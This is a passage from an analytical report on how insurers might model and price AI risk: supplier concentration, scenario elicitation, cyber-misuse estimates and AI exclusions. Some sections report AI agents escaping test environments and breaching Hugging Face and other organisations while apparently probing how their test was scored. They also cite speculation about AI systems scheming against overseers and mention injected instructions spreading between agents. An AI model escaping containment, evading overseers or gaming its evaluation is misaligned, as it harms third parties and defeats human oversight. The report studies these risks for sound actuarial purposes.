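These chances cover changes in the frequency and severity of losses. CyberCube warns that falling prices could make such rises more likely, because the same claims would then be a larger share of premiums. The 30-point rise in 2019 is consistent with the bottom row, since a 3% chance each year gives a 46% chance of at least one such year in 20.

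CyberCube produced these figures with its existing settings, and called Mythos a good reason to review the assumptions behind them. Its catastrophe model has a "High" frequency mode for periods when attacks become easier or attackers less cautious, and CyberCube suggested that both might now be true. The user decides whether to switch it on. If doing so doubled the failure rate of the single supplier in the first example, from 1% to 2% a year, the price before expenses would rise from $20m to $34m. The insurer could not tell from its own record which rate was right, because ten years without a failure would be likely at either.

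AI also helps defenders. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, using Mythos, released 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Each fix protects only the people who install it, and it also reveals to attackers where the older version is weak. CyberCube said it was still working with security researchers to determine whether AI helps attackers or defenders more at each stage of an attack.

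### When the shared supplier is an AI model

Most businesses that use advanced AI rent access to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies adapt to particular tasks. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, and elsewhere they describe it as market share. Neither deployments nor market share measures the three providers' share of an insurer's possible losses. A hospital that uses a model to check drug doses may spend less on it than an advertising agency does but face far larger claims.

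An AI provider's outage fits the cyber model well. The modeller can map customers to the provider, estimate how many have a second provider ready, and apply the waiting period. Splitting the original 1,000 firms equally among three independent providers would reduce the standard deviation from $99.5m to $57m. Trout and colleagues think most application developers already keep a backup with another provider, which would lower the loss further.

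The method fits less well when the model stays online and gives wrong answers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, who notes that AI can cause harm without anyone breaking into a system. A firm switches to its backup only if it notices the fault. Suppose an update causes a model to misapply a tax rule, and each of the 200 accountancy firms using it makes one mistake a week, costing a client $20,000. The loss is $4m if somebody notices within a week and $104m if it takes six months. No waiting period applies, and clients may sue years later. Their claims would fall under the firms' professional liability policies, which the insurer's cyber model does not cover.

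Leung and colleagues examined how the public materials for 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 kinds of AI threat. They conclude that dependence on a few foundation models is the only one that poses a new problem for insurability. They found no product that covers the combined losses this dependence could cause across many insurers' customers. A storm has a recognised trigger, and its severity can be measured physically, by wind speed for example. A foundation model could fail because an update made it worse at one class of question, someone found a security flaw, or a regulator withdrew it, and none of these has a comparable measure of severity.

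They argue that such a failure breaks three conditions for private insurance. Losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no bound, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover that maximum. The first point is sound, and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has made it too. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, he told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss at one company, but could not price thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model.

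The other two points depend on how the insurer writes its policies and who backs them. Limits cap what any one insurer owes, so 1,000 policies with $1m limits cannot cost more than $1bn. If the insurer had to hold that $1bn for this portfolio alone and give investors a 10% return, each firm would have to pay about $110,000 a year for $1m of cover, before expenses. If the same capital also backed hurricane and earthquake business, a load of one tenth of the standard deviation might be enough, and the price would be $20,000. Few firms would pay $110,000 to cover a 1% risk, but some might pay $20,000. The cover is therefore feasible only if reinsurers with a lot of unrelated business will take the risk, and they would want to know the failure rate first.

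Bond investors could supply more capital, but Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has found a suitable trigger for an AI catastrophe bond. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would pay nothing for the tax errors, and one that paid whenever a provider withdrew an update might pay when no insurer had lost anything. They compare six arrangements and expect contractual promises from AI providers and the use of second suppliers to develop first, and a government backstop last.

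### Losses that a supplier map would miss

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) draws on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings to identify five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance. Trout and colleagues separately list six sources of such losses. The last column of the table is an assessment of whether a map of each firm's suppliers would reveal the accumulation.

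| Source of accumulated loss | Example | Would a supplier map show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 60% of the cloud services that AI agents use | Yes |
| Applications and tools | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce could have exposed its users' customer data | Yes, if firms list their tools |
| Foundation models | OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Partly, since many firms reach a model through another company's product |
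| Weaknesses common to all models | Hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another | No, because they cross from one provider to another |
| Changes in the law | A court ruling that makes businesses liable for more of what their AI does | No, because the effect follows jurisdiction |
| Interactions between agents | Agents that react to one another, as trading programs do in a flash crash | No, because the agents may have different suppliers |

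Some of these have already caused insurers trouble in other forms. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to a crisis in American liability insurance in the 1980s. The spreading instructions have appeared only in demonstrations, and Trout and colleagues say that no failure among interacting agents has yet caused a catastrophic loss. They also note that developers replace much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to accumulate than losses from asbestos did.

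The bottom three rows weaken the case for relying on several providers. If one weakness affects all three leading models, using three suppliers spreads the insurer's risk no better than using one, and the standard deviation in the example rises from $57m back to $99.5m.

Modellers disagree about how far existing methods can be adapted. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum propose a framework for CyberCube that sorts AI events into six families. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re is more doubtful. It warns in a white paper that flaws in widely used AI models could cause simultaneous losses that existing methods struggle to model, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Both firms have a commercial interest in insurers' concern about these risks.

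### A $100bn disaster

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers might withdraw cover, businesses might stop adopting AI, regulators might react harshly, and investors might pull out.

Trout and colleagues assume the $100bn figure. They present it without describing a particular event, giving a probability or breaking the loss down by line of insurance, and they leave detailed scenarios to future research. The figure in the trillions comes from an analogy with two cyber scenarios that the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published in 2014 and 2015, one about corrupted software and the other about an attack on the American power grid. In one passage the loss is to American output, but in another, trillions are at risk in North America and Europe together.

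Their other analogy, with the September 2001 attacks, supports a much smaller loss. They put the total cost of those attacks at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, of which $56bn was direct loss of life and property. The remaining $94bn of lost output is 1.7 times the direct loss. At the same ratio, $100bn of direct damage would lead to about $170bn of lost output. Lost output of $3tn would require a ratio of 30.

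Trout and colleagues could reply that government help limited the damage after 2001, and that the economy now depends heavily on investment in AI. A recession could cause a $3tn loss, which is about 2% of five years of American output. But most of that loss would come from a collapse in confidence and investment, which could also follow disappointing profits without any disaster. Cyber and liability policies would pay for little of it. If insurance covered 1% to 10% of the direct damage, as it does for cyber losses, insurers would pay between $1bn and $10bn.

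AIUC has a commercial interest in the warning because it offers AI liability cover of up to $50m, tied to an audit against its own standard. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the company has backing from the Lloyd's market and that one of its founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The report containing the warning has more than 30 authors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and several insurers, but only Trout, who works for AIUC, is responsible for all of its claims. The long author list is therefore weak evidence for the $100bn scenario in particular.

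The company recommends that insurers exclude, for now, losses from failures at AI model providers, the part of the risk most likely to produce a huge combined claim. Its advice therefore does not simply serve its sales. Insurers currently rely on such exclusions and on limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Low limits alone would not be enough, since 2,000 policies with $50m limits could still cost $100bn.

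### What insurers do not know about their customers

An insurer could measure its accumulation on one AI provider without estimating how often the provider fails, just as it can add up the insured value within a circle on a map. To do this it needs to know which of its customers depend on the provider. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks the following:

- the share of AI agents that rely on the same three model providers
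- the share that rely on the same cloud hosts, tools and sources of data
- which agents interact with which others, and how much traffic passes between them

Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 firms has no such data and assumes that its customers match the market, with 80% of them divided equally among three providers. It would expect about 267 firms to depend on each provider. It then surveys the firms, and 300 say they use the largest provider directly. Another 400 use a customer-service product that a software company built on that provider's model, but they do not mention the provider because they have never dealt with it. With $1m limits, the insurer could lose up to $700m through this provider, compared with $267m in its first estimate and $300m based on its survey.

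Even with a complete list, an insurer estimating losses would need to know what each firm uses the model for, how much income the firm would lose without it, whether a person checks the model's answers, and whether anyone has tested the backup. These facts can change during the policy year, since a firm may move from a small trial to daily use within months. After a loss, the insurer would need records of what the model received and produced to tell a fault in the foundation model from a mistake by the company that adapted it. Without those records, the insurer could not tell whether 50 similar claims came from one event or from separate events.

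AI providers already hold some of this information, because they bill customers by usage. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with providers to track it. A provider can count a customer's requests, but it cannot see any backup contract the customer has with a rival provider, and it may not know which businesses use the customer's product.

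## Scenarios and probabilities for frontier AI harms

A map of shared suppliers shows which customers could suffer AI losses together, but a catastrophe model also needs an event catalogue, and past incidents can fill only part of it. Trout and colleagues find that the worst incidents appear to be growing more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A catalogue built from the incidents of 2022 would not have included those lawsuits.

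Researchers have proposed two ways to add the missing entries. Writers can imagine catastrophes and ask underwriters how likely and costly each would be, or analysts can break a known kind of harm into steps and estimate each step.

### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

In many fields, analysts know what can go wrong and mainly need to find out how often it does. Regulators already understand liver damage, for example, so for a new drug they have to estimate how many patients will suffer it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that for frontier AI the list of harms is itself incomplete. They sort catastrophic events into three classes:

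- Observed events have already happened.
- Imagined events have not happened, but somebody has described them in enough detail to estimate their cost.
- Unimagined events are possible, but nobody has thought of them.

Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined class to the imagined one, and the event moves to the observed class if it happens. Given unlimited time, people could learn of every possible event by waiting for each one to happen. "Dark speculation" is a proposed faster way to learn, in which people continually write scenarios and underwriters estimate each one. Suggested categories include disruption of transport, attacks on power grids, engineered pathogens and unauthorised control of weapons.

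They assume that losses in each category follow a compound Poisson process. Events arrive independently at a constant average rate, as in the storm examples, and each causes a random loss *Z*. If *N* events have happened by a given date,

Total loss so far = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N

If *r* is the yearly rate of events and *L* is the average loss per event, the expected loss is *r* × *L* a year. The full model also includes slow trends and small random changes, but the estimates omit these to focus on catastrophes.

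### Separating the writers from the underwriters

The procedure needs an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government, and a group of underwriters. It runs in rounds:

1. The agency writes a scenario as a chain of specific happenings, with actors, places and times.
2. The underwriters estimate the scenario's yearly rate and the loss it would cause.
3. They also update their estimates for observed kinds of event as new ones occur.
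4. The agency combines all the estimates into one expected loss.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimates, then writes another scenario.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to select a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. Underwriters can use the number of riders to estimate medical costs. The sequence of events also shows where someone could have prevented the loss, for instance by monitoring AI systems for such requests and checking laboratory supplies when someone makes one.

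Carpenter and colleagues separate scenario writers from underwriters so that the underwriters can assign a rate close to zero to a frightening scenario. The authors worry about "red line" events, whose expected losses are high enough for a regulator to delay or prohibit AI. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can produce a false alarm that an analyst who ignored the scenario would have avoided. The separation helps if underwriters correct exaggerated rates, and correct them more for larger catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues assume this ability in their favourable case but do not explain how underwriters would acquire it.

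Carpenter and colleagues take their precedent from the U.S. Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise, in particular its scenario of a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise is a precedent for only half of their procedure, because the Treasury does not ask insurers to estimate how often such a bomb will go off.

### Comparing the estimate with one from observed losses

The combined figure is called the process-knowable risk estimate:

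Estimate = Σ *r* × *L* (observed kinds of event) + Σ *r* × *L* (imagined kinds of event)

This is the average annual loss of a catalogue that contains both observed and imagined events. For observed events, *r* is the number of events divided by the years of record, and *L* is the average recorded loss. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both values.

The authors compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on observed losses and picks up only a share *p* of the imagined risk by chance. That analyst's estimate falls short by

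Shortfall = Σ (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* (imagined kinds of event)

Suppose observed AI incidents cost an insurer $5m each and happen twice a year, for an expected annual loss of $10m. Underwriters have also estimated two imagined events, one with an annual rate of 1% and a $1bn loss, the other with an annual rate of 0.1% and a $20bn loss. These add $10m and $20m, so the combined estimate is $40m a year. An analyst who noticed none of the imagined risk would estimate $10m, and one who noticed 30% of it would estimate $19m.

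Including the imagined events changes the risk load far more than the expected loss. With fixed losses, the standard deviation rises from about $7m for the observed incidents alone to $640m. If the load is one tenth of the standard deviation, the price before expenses would rise from $10.7m to $104m.

### What the comparison assumes

The paper calls the shortfall a bias, but measures it against the new estimate rather than the true risk. It assumes that the analyst who does not speculate cannot estimate the imagined events better than the underwriters can. It allows for errors in the underwriters' loss figures only if they average out to zero. If the underwriters' rates are systematically wrong, the comparison can reverse. The table uses the same example, with an analyst who notices none of the imagined risk.

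| True rates of the two imagined events | True expected loss | Error of the combined estimate ($40m) | Error of the estimate from observed losses ($10m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the underwriters estimated | $40m | None | $30m too low |
| One tenth of their estimates | $13m | $27m too high | $3m too low |
| Ten times their estimates | $310m | $270m too low | $300m too low |

The combined estimate is closer to the truth when the true expected loss from imagined events is more than half of the underwriters' estimate. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it generates new scenarios. The middle row is a counterexample if the bias also affects the rates.

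A detailed scenario is also less likely than the category it represents. Suppose underwriters give each of ten nerve-agent scenarios an annual rate of 0.1% and a loss of $2bn. If each rate refers only to its own scenario, and the scenarios do not overlap, the expected loss is the sum, $20m a year. If each rate is an estimate for nerve-agent attacks in general, the expected loss is the average, $2m a year. The paper adds up the scenarios in one formula and divides by their number in another, so an insurer using it would have to tell the underwriters which rate to estimate.

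Another error is to multiply a category's total rate by the simple average of its losses. This tends to overstate the expected annual loss, because the costliest scenarios are usually the rarest. In the three-event portfolio with losses of $50m, $200m and $500m, it would give $6.5m a year instead of the correct $2.5m.

The paper recognises other limits. Real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new exploit, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. An AI system working against its overseers might avoid the scenarios they had prepared for, which is a reason to keep some scenarios private. Neither estimate includes events that nobody imagined, and a long list of scenarios may lead its users to think that little is missing.

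In the paper's model, speculation is most valuable early, before other analysts notice the same dangers. The agency should write another scenario only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting it. These results are mathematical, and the paper does not test the procedure with real underwriters. According to the paper, the best way to test whether dark speculation is useful is to do it.

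### One ransomware attack in four factors

For a known kind of harm, an analyst can ask specialists for smaller quantities than the yearly rate of a whole catastrophe. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) divides a cyberattack into six parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of completing three successive steps, and the damage from a successful attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a similar structure for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each,

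Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine scenarios covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10m to $50m. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They steal and encrypt the victim's data, and hope for a ransom of about $100,000. The baseline assumes that AI gives them no real help. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with the "affiliates" who carry out attacks with software from the large ransomware gangs, then narrow them down to those that fit the scenario.

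| Filter | Central assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | Three gangs with 150 each, five with 50 each | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | Roughly a third | 200 |
| Attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
| Enter through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

With other plausible shares, the estimate ranges from 1 group to 40. Published figures relevant to the fourth filter range from 30% to 96%, partly because they measure different things. The authors chose 40% as the most directly usable.

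They estimate the number of attempts a year from the work each one takes. If half of all attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five and a quarter take ten, the average is 4.25 person-days, which they round up to five. Six people working full time could then make six attempts a week. Halving this to allow for waiting and coordination gives about 150 a year. The estimate from historical data was 350, and the authors settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

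The definition of an attempt matters a great deal. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each criminal involved. Murray and colleagues considered that rate implausible for the kind of attack they were modelling.

The table multiplies the two ranges. Its last row adds an invented 2% chance of success and invented damage of $500,000 per successful attack.

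| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Attempts by all groups | 75 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $0.75m | $20m | $200m |

The high figure is 267 times the low one, although both errors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product spans a factor of about 60. That range is for a familiar crime and does not include any estimate of the effect of AI.

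### From test scores to expected harm

To estimate that effect, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI system must detect, exploit or repair. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose five from each benchmark.
2. For each task, they ask experts to suppose that attackers have an AI system able to solve it and all easier ones. The experts estimate each factor on that assumption, with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.
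3. The experts discuss the results in a workshop and then revise their estimates, much as AIR's terrorism panel did.
4. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times.

The model divides an attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, and multiplies the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance of success. It also multiplies its four main factors together, so if AI raised each of them by half, expected harm would be about five times as high.

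Step 4 multiplies each expert's own estimates together before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 100 attempts each, and another expects 100 groups to make 1,000 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 100,000 attempts, which average 50,500. Averaging the groups and attempts separately before multiplying would give 30,250. The first method represents the experts' beliefs more faithfully, but the more pessimistic expert's estimate accounts for nearly all of the average.

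The output is the expected yearly harm with AI as a multiple of the expected yearly harm without it. With the best AI systems of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimates were significantly higher still with a system able to solve every benchmark task. The 2025 setting is already out of date because it predates Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown flaws.

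Human experts estimated AI's effect only for the ransomware scenario above. Each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks, and the work took weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists.

These simulated experts produced some odd results. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce harm. The explanations they gave mentioned tools that might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrow one, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates

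Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

A range from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 23.5. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, and expected harm drops by more than half.

### How far the experts disagree

Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of damage, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

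Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were hardly less confident when they disagreed with the group. One expert gave a value for a factor with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently overlooking the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard.

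The human experts' average for total harm was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results because a minority of very high results pulled it up. An insurer that used this average as its expected loss would be charging mainly for the highest estimates, and dropping one or two experts might change the price substantially.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans estimated an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. Agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that their estimates are right, since all five were the same AI model with different instructions.

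These comparisons don't show whether any of the estimates were right, because the study compares experts with one another and with an AI model, not with later attacks. The researchers accept that all the experts might be far from the true value. They know of no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in real harm, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Later crime statistics could provide a partial check, but they would be hard to interpret. By one count, the number of gangs listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after police took down the LockBit gang, and AI may have had nothing to do with the increase. Better defences could also hide a real effect of AI. A fairer test would compare how well similar teams do with and without AI in the same simulated network. This would measure only one of the four factors, and only for AI systems that already exist.

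### What a catalogue would still need

An event catalogue has to show the size and frequency of harmful events, which a single figure for expected yearly harm leaves out. In the invented example, $20m a year could come from 40 separate attacks costing $500,000 each, or from a single flaw that lets criminals into 400 companies at once, every ten years on average. The four-factor formula gives the same answer for both, but the second would need far more capital because many losses would occur together, as they can when companies share a supplier. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may want to know the chance of exceeding a given loss.

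The model also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers can get past the safeguards AI companies build into their products. Both choices push the estimates up. If only half of the groups could obtain an unrestricted AI system, roughly half of the estimated increase would disappear. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum would not be a total for the world or for one insurer's customers.

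The method has no baseline rate to multiply for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out. If no amateurs now attack uranium plants, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new rate directly. Dark speculation could supply the missing scenario, and underwriters could then estimate the probability of each step instead of guessing a single probability for the whole. This would make it easier to see where they disagree, but their rates would still be opinions.

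### Harm without an attacker

The ransomware model concerns misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Adversary models fit misuse directly, because criminals can move on from a protected company to another. Murray and colleagues model small and large companies in separate scenarios, so a gang that gives up on one group does not automatically appear in the other. An insurer covering both would need to add that link. The doubts that critics raised about attackers' knowledge in terrorism models would apply here too.

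Harm can also come from an AI agent that does something neither its developer nor its user wanted. A company's agent might delete the wrong records or send money to the wrong account. Nobody has chosen the victim, so there is no motive or budget to put into an adversary model. A model of accidents is a better starting point:

Expected loss = tasks per year × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody stops it × average loss

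Suppose an insurer's customers give their AI agents 50 million tasks a year. One task in a million leads to a harmful action, people or software stop 90% of these actions in time, and the rest cost $100,000 each. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If one task in 100,000 led to a harmful action, the expected loss would be $5m a year.

Developers can test the chance that an AI model takes a harmful action on a given task, unlike the yearly rate of terrorist attacks. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below one in a million, they would need about three million test runs without a harmful action, and the runs would have to resemble customers' real work. Even then, the number of harmful actions could vary widely from year to year, because thousands of copies of the same model might make the same mistake in the same week.

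Some unintended behaviour lies between an accident and an attack. An AI agent can pursue its assigned goal by means nobody approved, and may work around obstacles as an attacker would. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an AI system scheming against its overseers might prefer actions that people had not imagined and might time them to be unpredictable. Unpredictable timing would make it reasonable to approximate the actions as random events with a constant average rate. An adversary model could represent such a system only if analysts knew what it was trying to achieve and how much it knew about their defences.

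### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents reached real organisations' systems during tests that should have kept them isolated. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

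For an insurer, these cases resemble the failed bombs that RMS counted as fractions of an attack. They show that agents can escape a test and get into somebody else's computers, a risk that might not show up in a record of large insurance claims for years. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, so the case is closer to an agent using unapproved means to reach a goal than to ordinary misuse.

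METR's figure is the number of agents in one incident, whereas Anthropic's is a number of organisations. The 700 agents were exchanging messages, so they do not count as 700 independent events, and an insurer would probably treat the attack as a single event.

An insurer would also need the number of comparable tests without a breach to turn such counts into a rate. Three breaches would be a rate of 0.3% in 1,000 tests, but 0.0003% in a million. A useful total would include only tests in which agents had similar abilities and instructions, and some possible route to the internet. It would also have to cover every developer, since a company that keeps poor logs may find fewer breaches than one that searches carefully.

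Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. This would make the count of incidents more complete, but calculating a rate would also require developers to report how much testing they do.

That rate would also apply to tests rather than to customers' use of agents. Developers give agents hacking tasks to find out what they can do, which an accountancy firm does not. But customers run far more agents than developers test, often with access to real accounts and files. An insurer could use the incidents as evidence that the rate for ordinary customers is above zero, but could not estimate that rate from them.

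### If the rate doubled every four months

Every calculation so far assumes that the yearly rate stays constant while the policy is in force, which is doubtful because AI changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. There is no evidence that the rate of harm follows the same curve. Agents that can complete longer tasks might cause more harm, but the amount also depends on how many people use them, what access they have, and how quickly safeguards and defences improve. The simulated experts in the cyber study often expected little change until AI overcame a particular bottleneck, and then a jump.

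A hypothetical case can still show how much a changing rate would matter. Suppose the rate of a $100m event is 1% a year when a 12-month policy begins, and doubles every four months. It reaches 2% after four months, 4% after eight and 8% at the end. The average over the policy, as a multiple of the starting rate, is

(2³ − 1) ÷ (3 × ln 2) = 7 ÷ 2.08 ≈ 3.4

The expected loss is therefore about $3.4m instead of $1m. Many insurers also sell policies throughout the year from one price list, so a policy bought in the last month starts when the rate of expected loss is almost eight times its original level. The last column of the table gives the average for policies sold evenly over a year.

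| Time for the rate to double | Rate at the end of a 12-month policy | Average over the policy | Average for policies sold over a year at one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 × starting rate | 1 × | 1 × |
| 12 months | 2 × | 1.4 × | 2.1 × |
| 6 months | 4 × | 2.2 × | 4.7 × |
| 4 months | 8 × | 3.4 × | 11.3 × |

An insurer that gave the four rows equal weight would double its starting rate for a policy sold today. Under the bottom row, an insurer that based each year's price on the previous year's claims would collect an eighth of what it needed, even if those claims exactly matched the true rate for their year.

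Growth this fast would soon be detectable. If the annual rate starts at 1% and doubles every four months, the chance of three years without an event is about 9%, compared with 97% if the rate stays at 1%. Three years without an event would therefore raise the odds of a constant rate over a doubling one by a factor of about eleven. By contrast, 24 years without a certified terrorist attack barely help distinguish an annual rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

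An insurer that did not want to wait could sell shorter policies. Over three months, the average rate is only 1.3 times the starting rate, even if the rate doubles every four months. But the insurer would have to estimate a new starting rate each quarter, and it would learn almost nothing about a 1% event from a quarter without a loss.

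## Whether a model could move AI premiums

A catastrophe model can change the premium for AI risk only if insurers charge one. Most insurers that carry AI risk today don't charge separately for it, and many want the right to stop covering it. A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risk, but their limits are far below what the largest developers could owe.

### Silent cover and exclusions

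Policies written without AI in mind already pay for some AI losses. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, gives the examples of product liability insurance, which may cover a crash by a self-driving car, and employment practices insurance, which may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in such silent cover, according to PYMNTS, but AIUC sells explicit AI cover and so has an interest in a high figure. If the estimate is even roughly right, a catastrophe model that doubled the estimated loss from AI would leave most premiums unchanged, because they include no charge for AI.

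Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to policies that previously did not mention AI. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liability. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet, and told the Illinois regulator that claims from generative AI would probably increase over time, as AI Central reports.

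In January 2026 ISO, whose modelled loss costs had set off the dispute over terrorism rates in New York, published standard exclusions that any insurer can attach to a general liability policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three forms. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The forms define generative AI as any learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A speaker quoted in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by the insurance agents' association Big I, warned that the wording could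 exclude every loss in which AI played a part.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, or about 48 per state, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, so most of the 2,369 are probably the same requests repeated in different states. CSIS also cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. But insurers don't have to use the approved forms, and the Verisk executive who helped write ISO's forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them.

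An insurer can exclude a peril without estimating how often it will occur. A model could still influence that decision if its results led the insurer to believe it could charge enough to keep covering the peril.

### What the specialists sell

Leung and colleagues found 14 products and endorsements that cover AI explicitly. They counted a peril as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, and they call the result an upper bound. The table lists some of the main sellers, with details from CSIS, AI Central, Hindustan Times and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

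| Seller | Cover | What the insurer examines or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models, with limits up to $50m | The model's performance |
| Armilla, backed by Chaucer and Axis Capital | AI liability | Repeated assessments of model quality |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI | |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injury, damage and advertising claims against small businesses | |
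| QBE | Fines under the EU's AI Act | Compliance with the Act's governance rules |
| Beazley | | Answers to structured questions about AI governance |

These insurers often test a system in simulation before they cover it. They also limit their risk through policy wording. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer cannot explain. With such terms, the insurer does not have to forecast what next year's models will do, but a customer that upgrades mid-year may have no cover. Mosaic, a specialty insurer, covers some software that contains AI but declines large language models, which its European head of cyber insurance called "too much of a black box".

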